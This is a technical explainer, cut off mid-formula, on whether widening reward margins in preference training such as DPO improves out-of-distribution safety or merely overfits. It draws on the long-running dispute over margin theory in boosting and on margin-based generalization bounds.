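# Do larger reward margins make aligned behavior generalize, or just overfit?

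## What a reward margin is and how training widens it

Developers build a conversational language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, fits the model to a very large body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage, including many its developers don't want it to continue. Later stages, including preference training, narrow that range. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Developers use this method to make models more helpful and safer. For example, they might pair a refusal with a working recipe for a poison and mark the refusal as better.

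The reward margin measures how much more strongly the trained model favors the better answer in a preference pair than the model did before preference training. Training is designed to widen this margin, so it almost always does on the pairs it uses. It is harder to tell whether a wide margin also brings safe behavior on prompts unlike the training prompts, because the model may have learned to favor the right answer for a reason that doesn't carry over to them.

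### From a preference pair to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response (y₊) and a dispreferred response (y₋). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the final choice to stop. These products are very small (a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.3 each give about 10⁻⁵²), so researchers use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum (about −120 in this example). Each token's log-probability is usually negative, so a long answer tends to have a lower total than a short one, even when the long answer is better.

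Most preference training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every response a hidden score r and derives the probability of a preference from the difference between two scores:

P(y₊ preferred to y₋) = σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The formula requires differences to add up, so if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A must beat C by 2. Real raters' preferences may not follow this rule. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that when preferences break it, part of the resulting error can remain no matter how large the model grows.

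In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a network that scores a response to a prompt, to fit the recorded preferences under Bradley–Terry. Then they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the language model would shift toward responses for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

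Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the known solution of the penalized problem, in which the best model is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted by its score:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Solving for the score gives

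r(y) = β · log[π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, which makes it hopeless to compute. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference Z cancels. Put the model under training, π, in place of π_opt, and the difference becomes

m = β · { log[π(y₊) / π_ref(y₊)] − log[π(y₋) / π_ref(y₋)] }

This m is the reward margin. The DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(m), which equals log(1 + e^(−m)), and training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

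### One pair, worked through

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −150 and the dispreferred response −120. After some training with β = 0.1, a common setting, they are −155 and −145. The preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 5 and the dispreferred response's by 25, a relative change of 20 in favor of the preferred response. Multiplying this by β gives a reward margin of 2. The modeled preference, σ(2), is now 88%, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127.

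This is good progress as measured by the loss, but the trained model is still about 22,000 times more likely to produce the dispreferred response than the preferred one, because the log-probability gap between them only went from −30 to −10. The preferred response has also become less probable than before training. Researchers call this likelihood displacement when the preference loss falls at the same time. The loss has no term for any response other than these two, so the lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared. Chen, Malladi and colleagues point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) that some of these responses may be undesirable.

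The same work gives the exact condition for correcting the ranking. If the reference model favors the wrong response by c in log-probability, the loss on that pair has to fall to −log σ(βc) before the trained model ranks the two correctly. Here c is 30, so the loss has to fall to 0.049, which corresponds to a margin of 3.

### Why the loss never stops pushing

Training changes the model's weights along the gradient of the loss. For one pair, Rafailov and colleagues' gradient is

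−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y₊) − ∇ log π(y₋)]

The bracketed term is the direction that raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. The factor σ(−m), which equals one minus the modeled preference, scales how far the pair moves the model in that direction. The trained model usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so every pair starts at margin 0.

| Reward margin | Relative log-probability change at β = 0.1 | Modeled preference | Loss | Gradient weight σ(−m) |
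|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 30 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 50 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The weight on a pair shrinks quickly as its margin grows but stays positive at every finite margin, so widening the margin always lowers the loss. At margin 5 the weight is about one seventy-fifth of its starting value. Pairs with small margins therefore contribute most of the update in a short run, and the lack of a stopping point matters more the longer training continues.

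Wills and colleagues show that expected loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the true preference, so with perfect data, training would stop widening the margin there. If 80% of raters prefer y₊, the best margin is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. At β = 0.1, reaching it means multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by 4¹⁰, about a million. If every rater prefers y₊, however, the best margin is infinite.

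Actual datasets look like the second case. Most record a single rater's choice or only the majority's, as Chen and colleagues note, so an 80% preference enters training as if it were 100%. Even with three independent raters per pair, an 80% preference would come out unanimous about half the time. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show that when recorded preferences are one-sided, the optimum of the DPO loss gives the dispreferred response zero probability whatever the value of β. The penalty meant to keep the model near the reference model therefore loses its effect where the labels look most certain. They argue that RLHF partly avoids this because in practice its reward model underfits the data and never reaches the infinite scores that would fit the data perfectly.

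This argument describes where training would end if it ran forever on a model that could fit each pair separately. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues support it with small bandit problems, toy settings with a handful of possible actions, and they acknowledge that stopping early limits the overfitting. The argument shows that the DPO loss has no safeguard against overfitting, but how much a real run overfits has to be measured.

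### Four quantities called "margin"

Papers on preference training use the word "margin" for at least four different numbers, and some apparent disagreements come from nothing more than this.

| Quantity | Definition | Value for the worked pair |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability gap | log π(y₊) − log π(y₋) | −10 |
| Reward margin | β times the change in that gap since the reference model | 2 |
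| Target margin | A number subtracted from the reward margin inside the loss | 0 in plain DPO |
| Rated gap | The preferred response's quality score minus the dispreferred one's, from a reward model or a person | Fixed by the rater before training |

The raw gap determines which response the model is more likely to write. The reward margin measures only how far training has moved that gap, and the two can have opposite signs, as the worked pair shows. The reward margin also depends on β. A relative change of 20 gives a margin of 2 at β = 0.1 and 10 at β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, so comparing margins from runs with different β is not very informative.

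The rated gap is a property of the data. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with advice on relieving work stress. Outdoor sports at the weekend scores 0.9 and stretching during breaks scores 0.8, which is a narrow gap. Sharing worries with other people scores 0.8 and drinking more alcohol scores 0.1, which is a wide one. Sun and colleagues call these gaps "reward margins", the name other researchers use for the quantity in the DPO loss. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the rated gap the "explicit" margin and the quantity in the DPO loss the "implicit" margin. It takes absolute values of both, so a model that strongly favors the wrong answer also has a large implicit margin.

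In theory, the reward margin equals the difference between the true scores at the optimum of the RLHF problem. Huang and colleagues observe that DPO does not target that value, because its updates only push the margin up. The gap between the reward model's scores can also be a bad target. In one of their examples, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model's own margin favored the correct answer by 5.5 points. Training on that pair would push the margin toward the incorrect answer.

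The experimenter chooses the target margin. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) computes it from the rated gap, so a toxic answer has to end up further below its alternative than a slightly clumsy one does. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses one constant γ for all pairs, usually between 0.5 and 1.5. SimPO also drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token, so the margin in its loss is a rescaled, length-adjusted version of the raw gap.

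Either way, the loss becomes −log σ(m − γ), so each loss in the table above now occurs at a margin larger by γ. A pair that has just reached its target margin still has a gradient weight of 0.5, the same as a pair in plain DPO before training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) similarly observes that SimPO's push stays strong after the preferred response has become the more probable one.

### What counts as overfitting, and what counts as safe

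Preference accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model ranks the preferred response higher. Chen and colleagues compare the responses' raw probabilities, arguing that users receive text sampled from the trained model, not from its ratio to the reference model. Wills and colleagues instead count a pair as correct when its reward margin is positive, as do Im and Li (2024) in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*. The worked pair is correct by reward margin but not by raw probability.

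Preference training has surprisingly little effect on how many pairs a model ranks correctly. Chen and colleagues found raw ranking accuracies below 60% for most of the preference-trained models they examined. One of them, Zephyr 7B DPO, ranked 42% of pairs correctly on a validation set where perfect optimization would typically have given 99%. They also followed a 2.8-billion-parameter model through DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the growth in margin was on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Meng and colleagues similarly found only about half of the training pairs in the right order after DPO, judged by average log-probability. Chen and colleagues' training runs used one dataset and models of at most 7 billion parameters,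 but within that range DPO ordinarily widens the margin while barely changing ranking accuracy.

Overfitting occurs when the loss on training pairs keeps falling while the loss on held-out pairs rises. Over-optimization is training past the point where a higher measured reward still means better behavior, and it can begin before overfitting does. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's) began to drop while the held-out loss was still falling. Rafailov and colleagues left over-optimization in DPO as an open question in 2023. Barla, Nevali and colleagues call it well known in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026).

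Held-out pairs usually come from the same collection as the training pairs, so they don't test out-of-distribution safety, which means safe behavior on prompts that differ in kind from the training prompts. An example is a request for weapon instructions inside a role-play when all the training requests were direct. Rafailov and colleagues did test DPO on a new distribution by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on news articles. The DPO model's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for a model trained with RLHF. That experiment measured summary quality and did not vary the margin, so it doesn't show whether larger margins improve out-of-distribution safety.

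Safety tests mostly report three rates. The harmful response rate is the share of plainly worded harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. The attack success rate is the same share after someone has altered the prompts to get around the model's training, for example by disguising the request or adding text that suppresses refusals. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, that the model declines. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on the first two rates, so they mean little without the third.

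### Two hypotheses

The first view, the generalization hypothesis, is that a wider margin makes aligned behavior more robust. Suppose that disguising a harmful request shifts the relative log-probability by 15 toward the harmful answer. At β = 0.1 this lowers the margin by 1.5, which makes a margin of 1 negative but leaves a margin of 2 positive. Preference accuracy treats margins of 1 and 2 the same, because it counts only whether each margin is positive. Meng and colleagues cite the finding that wider margins help classifiers generalize, and Im and Li prove that, under certain conditions, positive margins extend to new pairs from the training distribution.

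Under the overfitting hypothesis, the extra margin comes from fitting noise and shortcuts in the training pairs. Sun and colleagues argue that pairs with nearly equal scores lead a model to fit weak or conflicting signals. Shortcuts are features, such as style or length, that distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one without reflecting the intended difference. In *More is Less* (2025), when the pairs combined a model's own responses with responses from outside sources, the training loss fell rapidly but the model resisted jailbreaks poorly. The paper suggests that the model had learned superficial differences between the two sources.

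The two hypotheses predict different results when the margin grows and preference accuracy stays flat. If the generalization hypothesis is right, margins on held-out and unfamiliar prompts should grow along with the training margins, attack success should fall, and over-refusal should stay about the same. If the overfitting hypothesis is right, the training margins should grow more than the others, and harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts should hold steady or increase. A shortcut could still produce a misleading improvement. A model that has learned to refuse any prompt containing an alarming word will give fewer harmful answers to plainly worded requests, but its over-refusal will rise and it will still answer disguised requests.

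The main question is whether the margin on training prompts carries over to unfamiliar prompts at all. The example of the disguised request assumed that it does, and that the disguise then reduces it. If the model processes the disguised request as a different kind of prompt, the margin on the original request gives no protection. Meng and colleagues caution that the benefit they cite for classifiers applies to models trained from random initial weights, whereas preference training starts from a model that already has abilities to lose. In their experiments, the quality of the generated text rose as the target margin increased, then fell when the target became too large, so each hypothesis may hold over part of the range.

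## The dispute over margins in boosting

The idea that wider margins help a model generalize is older than preference training. Researchers have argued about it since the 1990s for classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Much of the argument concerns boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one. Boosting is a useful case because experimenters found ways to widen its margins and could then count the errors on new data.

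### Votes, margins and a puzzle

The weak classifiers in boosting, also called base classifiers, are usually small decision trees. A decision tree sorts an input through a series of questions about its features, such as whether a certain pixel is dark, until the input reaches a leaf that names a class. Boosting weights each tree's vote, and the combination, called a voting classifier, picks the class with the largest total.

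The best-known boosting algorithm is AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s. It starts with equal weight on every training example and then repeats three steps for as many rounds as the experimenter wants:

1. Train a tree on the weighted examples and measure its weighted error ε.
2. Give the tree a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so that more accurate trees get larger votes.
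3. Multiply the weight of every example the tree got wrong by e^α and of every example it got right by e^(−α), then rescale the weights so that they sum to one.

Suppose a tree has a weighted error of 30%. Its vote is 0.42, and the weight of each example is multiplied by 1.53 if the tree got it wrong and by 0.65 if the tree got it right. After rescaling, the examples it got wrong make up half of the total weight, up from 30%, so the next tree can't do well without getting many of them right.

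The margin of a training example measures how decisively the trees vote for its correct class. With two classes, it is the total vote for the correct class minus the total vote for the wrong one, divided by the sum of all votes. If trees holding 80% of the vote are right about an example, its margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Margins run from −1, when every tree is wrong, to 1, when every tree is right. The combined vote is right whenever the margin is positive. With more than two classes, the vote subtracted is that of the wrong class with the most votes. Dividing by the sum of all votes makes this a normalized margin, so multiplying every tree's vote by ten leaves it unchanged. DPO's reward margin has no such division and no upper limit.

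Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, used these margins to explain why AdaBoost's test error can keep falling after its training error reaches zero. They ran AdaBoost on a letter-recognition task with 26 classes, on which a single tree misclassified 13.8% of the test examples. With five trees, the vote made no errors on the training data and had a test error of 8.4%. With 1,000 trees, which had more than two million nodes in total, the test error fell to 3.1%. An earlier bound by Freund and Schapire grew with the number of trees, so it predicted that the test error would eventually rise.

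Training error had been zero since round 5, so it couldn't explain the improvement in test error. But the margins were still growing. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did. Schapire and colleagues argued that this growth caused the improvement. Preference training can also widen the reward margin while preference accuracy stays flat.

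AdaBoost increased the small margins partly by reducing the large ones. Bagging, another voting method, trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives all trees equal votes. In Schapire and colleagues' experiments, bagging gave up to half of the training examples a margin of 1, while AdaBoost's largest margins stayed well below 1. Yet bagging's test error on the letter task was 6.6%, about twice AdaBoost's. Very large margins on easy examples apparently helped less than moderate margins on hard ones.

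### The 1998 bound, term by term

Schapire and colleagues supported the explanation with a theorem. Leaving out a small term for the confidence level, it states that with high probability, for every voting classifier and every threshold θ above 0,

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + C · √( ln|H| · ln m / (θ² · m) )

The test error is the probability of misclassifying a new example from the same distribution as the training examples. The first term on the right counts training examples that the vote gets wrong or gets right by only a small margin. In the second term, the complexity term, m is the number of training examples, |H| is the number of base classifiers the algorithm could have chosen from, and C is a constant. The number of trees in the vote doesn't appear in the bound, so this bound, unlike the earlier one, is compatible with 1,000 trees doing better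 than five.

With 10,000 training examples and 1,000 possible base classifiers, the complexity term without its constant is about 0.80 at θ = 0.1 and 0.27 at θ = 0.3. If nearly all of a classifier's training margins are above 0.3, setting θ = 0.3 gives the smaller complexity term and keeps the first term small. If many of the margins lie between 0.1 and 0.3, θ = 0.3 makes the first term large and θ = 0.1 makes the complexity term large. The bound therefore improves as the training margins grow.

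The proof explains why margins should matter. It approximates the full vote with a committee of N trees, drawn at random with each tree's chance equal to its share of the vote, and gives them equal votes. The chance that the committee's margin on an example falls short of the full vote's margin by more than θ/2 is at most e^(−Nθ²/8). When margins are large, a small committee therefore nearly always agrees with the full vote, even if the full vote has 1,000 trees. There are at most |H|^N committees of size N, and if N is small, that is few enough for training performance to be a reliable guide to test performance for all of them at once. The required N grows as 1/θ², so margins of 0.3 need a committee only a ninth as large as margins of 0.1 do.

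The theorem gives an upper bound on the error, so the actual error may be much lower. Schapire and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds were very loose and became meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples. They offered the theorem as a qualitative explanation for the shape of the error curves. If a bound is far above the actual error, widening the margins can lower the bound while the error stays the same or rises.

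### Larger minimum margins, worse test error

If margins explain AdaBoost's success, an algorithm that produces larger margins should do even better. The simplest target is the minimum margin, the smallest margin of any training example. When θ is just below the minimum margin, the first term of the bound is zero.

In *Boosting in the Limit*, Grove and Schuurmans (1998) used linear programming to build voting classifiers with larger minimum margins than AdaBoost's. These classifiers generalized worse than AdaBoost's more often than they did better. Grove and Schuurmans concluded that no simple version of the minimum-margin explanation could be complete.

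Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, made the challenge sharper with an algorithm called arc-gv. It differs from AdaBoost only in the size of each tree's vote. Write γ for a tree's edge, which is 1 − 2ε, and ρ for the minimum margin of the vote so far. AdaBoost's vote can then be written as ½ ln((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)), and arc-gv subtracts a second term from it:

α = ½ ln((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)) − ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

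The tree with 30% error has an edge of 0.4. If the minimum margin has reached 0.2, arc-gv gives this tree a vote of 0.22, while AdaBoost gives it 0.42. Under arc-gv, a tree with an edge of only 0.2 would get no vote. As long as the trees' edges are large enough, the minimum margin under arc-gv converges to the largest value that any weighting of the available trees could reach.

Breiman ran both algorithms for 100 rounds with trees of fixed size. In the most striking experiments, with 16-leaf trees, arc-gv had larger margins than AdaBoost across the whole distribution but did worse on test data in almost every case. Breiman also proved a bound based on the minimum margin that is tighter than the 1998 bound. Apart from constants, it removes the square root from the complexity term, so the 0.80 and 0.27 above become 0.64 and 0.07. By this bound, arc-gv should have had an even clearer advantage.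 Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

### Were the trees equally complex?

Both bounds depend on the complexity of the base classifiers as well as on margins. Breiman had tried to hold complexity constant by giving every tree the same number of leaves. In *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) checked whether that was enough. They repeated the comparison on five data sets with 16-leaf trees, running each algorithm for 500 rounds because the difference in margins was not clear at 100. The results below are averages over ten random splits of the data. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions between its root and any leaf.

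| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Minimum margin, AdaBoost | Minimum margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 3.04% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 3.46% | 7.69% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
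| DNA splice sites | 3.18% | 3.45% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Breiman's result held on all five data sets, but arc-gv's trees were also deeper on all five. A deep tree can apply a long series of tests to single out a few training examples, and allowing more depth makes many more tree shapes possible. In the bound's terms, arc-gv was choosing from a larger H. Reyzin and Schapire argued that arc-gv had obtained its larger margins by using more complex trees, and that this complexity cancelled the benefit of the margins.

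Reyzin and Schapire's evidence for this is uneven. When the algorithms learn to tell the digit 1 from 7, the average depths of their trees differ by less than 1%, yet arc-gv's error is almost twice AdaBoost's. Reyzin and Schapire also measured overfitting directly, as the gap between each tree's error on training data and on test data. Arc-gv's trees had the larger gap on every data set, but only by about 5% to 17% (2.0 percentage points against 1.9 for the digits 1 and 7). The largest difference in test error, on ionosphere, comes from test sets of only 36 examples, so it amounts to about one and a half extra errors per split.

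They then repeated the experiment with decision stumps, which are trees with a single split and so cannot differ in depth. They ran each algorithm for 100 rounds and averaged the results over 100 trials. Arc-gv now reached the larger minimum margin on only three of the five data sets, and its average margins were much smaller, between 0.05 and 0.14 compared with 0.20 to 0.36 for AdaBoost. AdaBoost had the lower test error on every data set except breast cancer. Reyzin and Schapire concluded that arc-gv had raised its minimum margin by making the rest of the distribution worse, and that what matters is the distribution as a whole. Even *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (2020) counts the stump results as support for the view that better margins improve generalization.

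The stump results answer Breiman's objection but provide little positive evidence for the theory. The differences in test error were small compared with the differences in margin. For the digits 1 and 7, AdaBoost's average margin was 0.36 and arc-gv's was 0.14, but their test errors were 1.10% and 1.12%. The experiment also never produced the decisive case, in which one classifier has larger margins throughout at the same complexity. Reyzin and Schapire left open whether arc-gv could ever achieve that without "cheating" on complexity.

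### From the minimum to the whole distribution

Breiman's bound was still a problem for this defense because it was tighter than the 1998 bound and depended only on the minimum margin, which had failed to predict test error. Theorists who favored the margin explanation therefore looked for a bound that was tighter than Breiman's and used more of the margin distribution.

Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011) based their bound on what they called the equilibrium margin. For each share q of the training examples, they took the largest θ such that at most that share has a margin of θ or less. A larger q allows a larger θ, which lowers the bound's complexity term, but it also allows more training examples to have margins of θ or less. The equilibrium margin is the θ at which the bound is lowest. This bound is uniformly tighter than Breiman's, and in their experiments AdaBoost usually had both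 a larger equilibrium margin and a lower test error than an alternative based on linear programming.

Gao and Zhou (2013), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, connected these results through the kth margin, which is the kth smallest margin in the training set. Setting k = 1 gives a bound much like Breiman's, and choosing the best k gives one much like Wang and colleagues'. Write q for the share of training examples with margin below θ and D for ln|H| · ln m / (θ² · m). In the simplified form that later papers use, and without constants, the kth-margin bound is

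test error ≤ q + D + √(q · D)

With the same 10,000 training examples and 1,000 base classifiers, suppose the minimum margin is 0.1 but only 2% of the examples have a margin below 0.3.

| Bound, without constants | Threshold used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Schapire and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Schapire and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29 |
| Breiman | 0.1, the minimum margin | 0.64 |
| Gao and Zhou | 0.3 | 0.02 + 0.07 + 0.04 = 0.13 |

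Breiman's bound depends on the smallest margin in the training set, which may belong to an outlier or a mislabeled example. Gao and Zhou's bound can count the worst 2% of examples as errors and benefit from the large margins of the rest. An algorithm that raises the minimum margin but lowers all the others, as arc-gv did with stumps, can therefore get a worse bound. Gao and Zhou also proved a bound that depends on the average margin and its variance.

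These numbers can be used to compare bounds but not to predict error. With the constants restored, Breiman's theorem gives an upper bound of about 3.3 on the error rate, which can't exceed 1, even when all 10,000 examples have a margin of at least 0.3.

Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019) showed in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* that, apart from a logarithmic factor in one term, no bound of this form can improve on Gao and Zhou's kth-margin bound for all distributions. They constructed data distributions on which some voting classifier has large margins on nearly all training examples, yet its test error almost reaches the bound. Part of the construction puts most of the probability on one easy input and spreads the rest over many rare inputs with random labels. Many of the rare inputs never appear in training, so any algorithm has to guess their labels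 and gets about half wrong. The set of base classifiers is rich enough to fit the rare inputs that do appear with a decent margin, so the training margins don't reveal these errors. This is a worst-case result, and test error on real data may be much lower.

For infinite sets of base classifiers, theorists replace ln|H| with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the base classifiers can label in every possible way. The gap between the upper and lower bounds was wider in this case until *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025) improved on Gao and Zhou's upper bound by nearly a logarithmic factor. Only very slowly growing factors now separate the upper and lower bounds.

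Høgsgaard and Larsen also show that AdaBoost's large margins don't make it the best possible learner. When every base classifier beats chance by a fixed amount, AdaBoost provably gives all training examples a margin of roughly that size. In the worst case, however, its error exceeds the theoretical optimum by a logarithmic factor. Training AdaBoost on three independent samples and taking a majority vote removes this excess on average. The improvement comes from averaging over samples, not from enlarging the margins on any one of them.

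### Raising every margin with the same trees

Reyzin and Schapire could not produce the decisive case, in which margins are larger throughout but the trees are the same. Martinez and Gray (2019), in *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory*, found a direct way to construct it. They trained AdaBoost, kept its trees, and used linear programming to choose new voting weights for them. The program maximizes the smallest improvement in any example's margin without letting any margin shrink. The minimum, average, median and every other percentile therefore rise or stay the same, and the base classifiers are exactly as complex as before.

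On the ionosphere data, with 750 four-leaf trees, every margin rose by at least 0.033 and the test error fell from 6.60% to 5.66%. On a set of Australian credit applications, with 500 16-leaf trees, every margin rose by at least 0.030, but the test error rose from 11.06% to 14.42%. The equilibrium margin also rose on the credit data, from 0.236 to 0.283, so Wang and colleagues' refinement would also have wrongly predicted a lower test error.

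Martinez and Gray then compared the original and reweighted votes on 20 data sets. The counts below show how many data sets each did better on with four-leaf trees. The rest were ties.

| Number of trees | AdaBoost better | Reweighted votes better |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | 2 |
| 500 | 3 | 2 |
| 750 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6 |

With stumps, the program could rarely improve the margins, and test errors hardly changed. Martinez and Gray conclude that the margin theory is an overinterpretation of a correct bound and that larger margins are not enough for better performance.

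The tally supports that conclusion but not a stronger one. Martinez and Gray write that the reweighted votes did worse more often than not, yet across the four rows those votes did better 12 times and worse 10 times, and with 1,000 trees they were clearly ahead. Many of the test sets were also small. On ionosphere, errors fell from 7 to 6 among 106 test examples, and on credit they rose from 23 to 30 among 208. The most reasonable reading is that raising every margin by a few hundredths, with the trees held fixed, has no consistent effect on test error.

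One possible reason is that the linear program gave votes to only 90 of the 750 trees in the ionosphere example and 94 of the 500 in the credit example. Averaging over fewer trees cancels out less of their individual error, which might offset the benefit of larger margins. The bounds don't account for this because they depend on the set of possible trees, not on how many receive a vote.

Other attempts to optimize margins have gone better. Martinez and Gray report that DOOM, an algorithm that minimizes an average loss over all the margins, outperformed AdaBoost in most of its authors' examples. They also report that MD-Boost, which raises the average margin while reducing the variance, outperformed AdaBoost on many standard data sets. Neither algorithm raises every margin, so their success is hard to attribute to larger margins as such. It fits better with the view that the shape of the margin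 distribution matters.

### The same dispute in neural networks

Doubling the weights of a neural network's last layer doubles the gap between its scores for the correct and the wrong class without changing any decision, so a margin is informative only relative to the size of the weights. As Schapire and colleagues note, Peter Bartlett had already proved a bound for networks with small weights that depends on the size of the weights and the distribution of margins. In 2017 Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky extended this approach to deep networks, dividing the margin by a quantity based mainly on how much each layer can stretch its input.

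In 2018, Weizhi Zhu, Yifei Huang and Yuan Yao used these normalized margins to look for what they called "Breiman's dilemma" in image classifiers, in which the whole distribution of training margins improves but test error doesn't. They tracked the margins on training and test images as several convolutional networks learned. When a network's capacity was comparable to the complexity of the data, both sets of margins moved in similar ways, and the training margins could predict the trend of the test error. When the network was too expressive for the data, the training margins improved throughout but the test margins moved differently, so the training margins no longer predicted the trend. An over-expressive network's training margins look at least as good as those of a well-matched one, so researchers need held-out data to tell the two cases apart.

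Tests across many networks have also given mixed results. In 2019 Yiding Jiang, Dilip Krishnan and colleagues predicted the difference between training and test accuracy from the distribution of margins at several layers of each network, and found a strong correlation on two standard image data sets. In 2020 a larger study by Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 proposed predictors on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Many predictors based on the size of the weights, including those from margin bounds, did poorly, and some correlated with generalization in the opposite direction from what theory predicted. The two results are compatible, because a regression fitted to the whole margin distribution can pick up patterns that a worst-case formula misses. However, neither study deliberately enlarged the margins, and margins that predict generalization may stop doing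 so once they become the training objective.

### What carries over to preference training

AdaBoost and DPO weight training examples in similar ways. In AdaBoost, an example's weight is proportional to e^(−M), where M is its margin before normalization. DPO's gradient weight σ(−m) is nearly e^(−m) when the reward margin m is large. Both methods therefore keep updating the model after it gets every training example right, and they give the most weight to the examples with the smallest margins.

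The most useful lesson from boosting is to look at the whole distribution of margins. The average reward margin can double just because easy pairs became easier. This is largely what Chen and colleagues observed in DPO, where most of the margin growth came from pairs the model already ranked correctly. The minimum margin is also a poor summary, since preference data contain errors and the pair with the smallest margin may be mislabeled. Reporting the share of pairs below several thresholds, for both training and held-out pairs, is more informative.

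A fair comparison also has to hold complexity fixed. Breiman fixed the number of leaves but overlooked the depth of the trees. In preference training, a run with a larger target margin also has larger gradient weights, so after the same number of steps it has usually moved further from the reference model. If it behaves differently, either the margin or the distance could be the cause. Martinez and Gray could separate margins from complexity by reweighting a fixed set of trees, but preference training has no obvious equivalent, because the reward margin itself measures how far the model has moved on a pair. Experimenters can at least use the same starting model and data, and compare runs at equal distance from the reference model.

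The bounds themselves don't apply to reward margins, because they require a normalized margin and the reward margin isn't normalized. They also require a set of base classifiers, H, that is small relative to the data. For a million possible trees, ln|H| (the natural log of the number of classifiers) is about 14, whereas counting every setting of 7 billion 16-bit weights gives about 78 billion. Preference training probably explores only a tiny part of those settings, but the boosting theorems provide no way to identify which part.

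AdaBoost's resistance to overfitting may not carry over either. Martinez and Gray note that boosting does overfit as rounds accumulate, especially when the data are noisy. Human preference data are noisy. Extra margin is also less harmful in a classifier than in a language model. Once a voting classifier gets an example right, widening the margin on that example doesn't change its answer. A language model samples text from its probabilities, so widening a reward margin can change what it writes even when the ranking of the two responses stays the same, for example through likelihood displacement.

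Every bound for voting classifiers described here assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A disguised harmful request breaks that assumption, so even a perfect margin theory for boosting would not explain out-of-distribution safety.

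## What theorems say about preference-trained language models

The boosting bounds don't cover reward margins, but researchers have since proved theorems about simplified versions of preference training. These describe how fast margins grow, when positive margins extend to new pairs, and how the lack of a stopping point affects the model. Separate work on linear classifiers explains why a model with the largest possible margins can fail when the data change. In all of this work, the features that produce a margin matter more than its size.

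### Doubling a margin without changing a ranking

A language model's earlier layers turn a prompt into a long list of numbers, its embedding. The last layer multiplies the embedding by a matrix of weights to get a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the difference between two words' scores is the log-probability gap between them. Suppose that preference training changes only this last layer and that each response is a single word, such as "Yes" or "No". The reward margin for a prompt x is then

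m(x) = β · (ΔW₊ − ΔW₋) · g(x)

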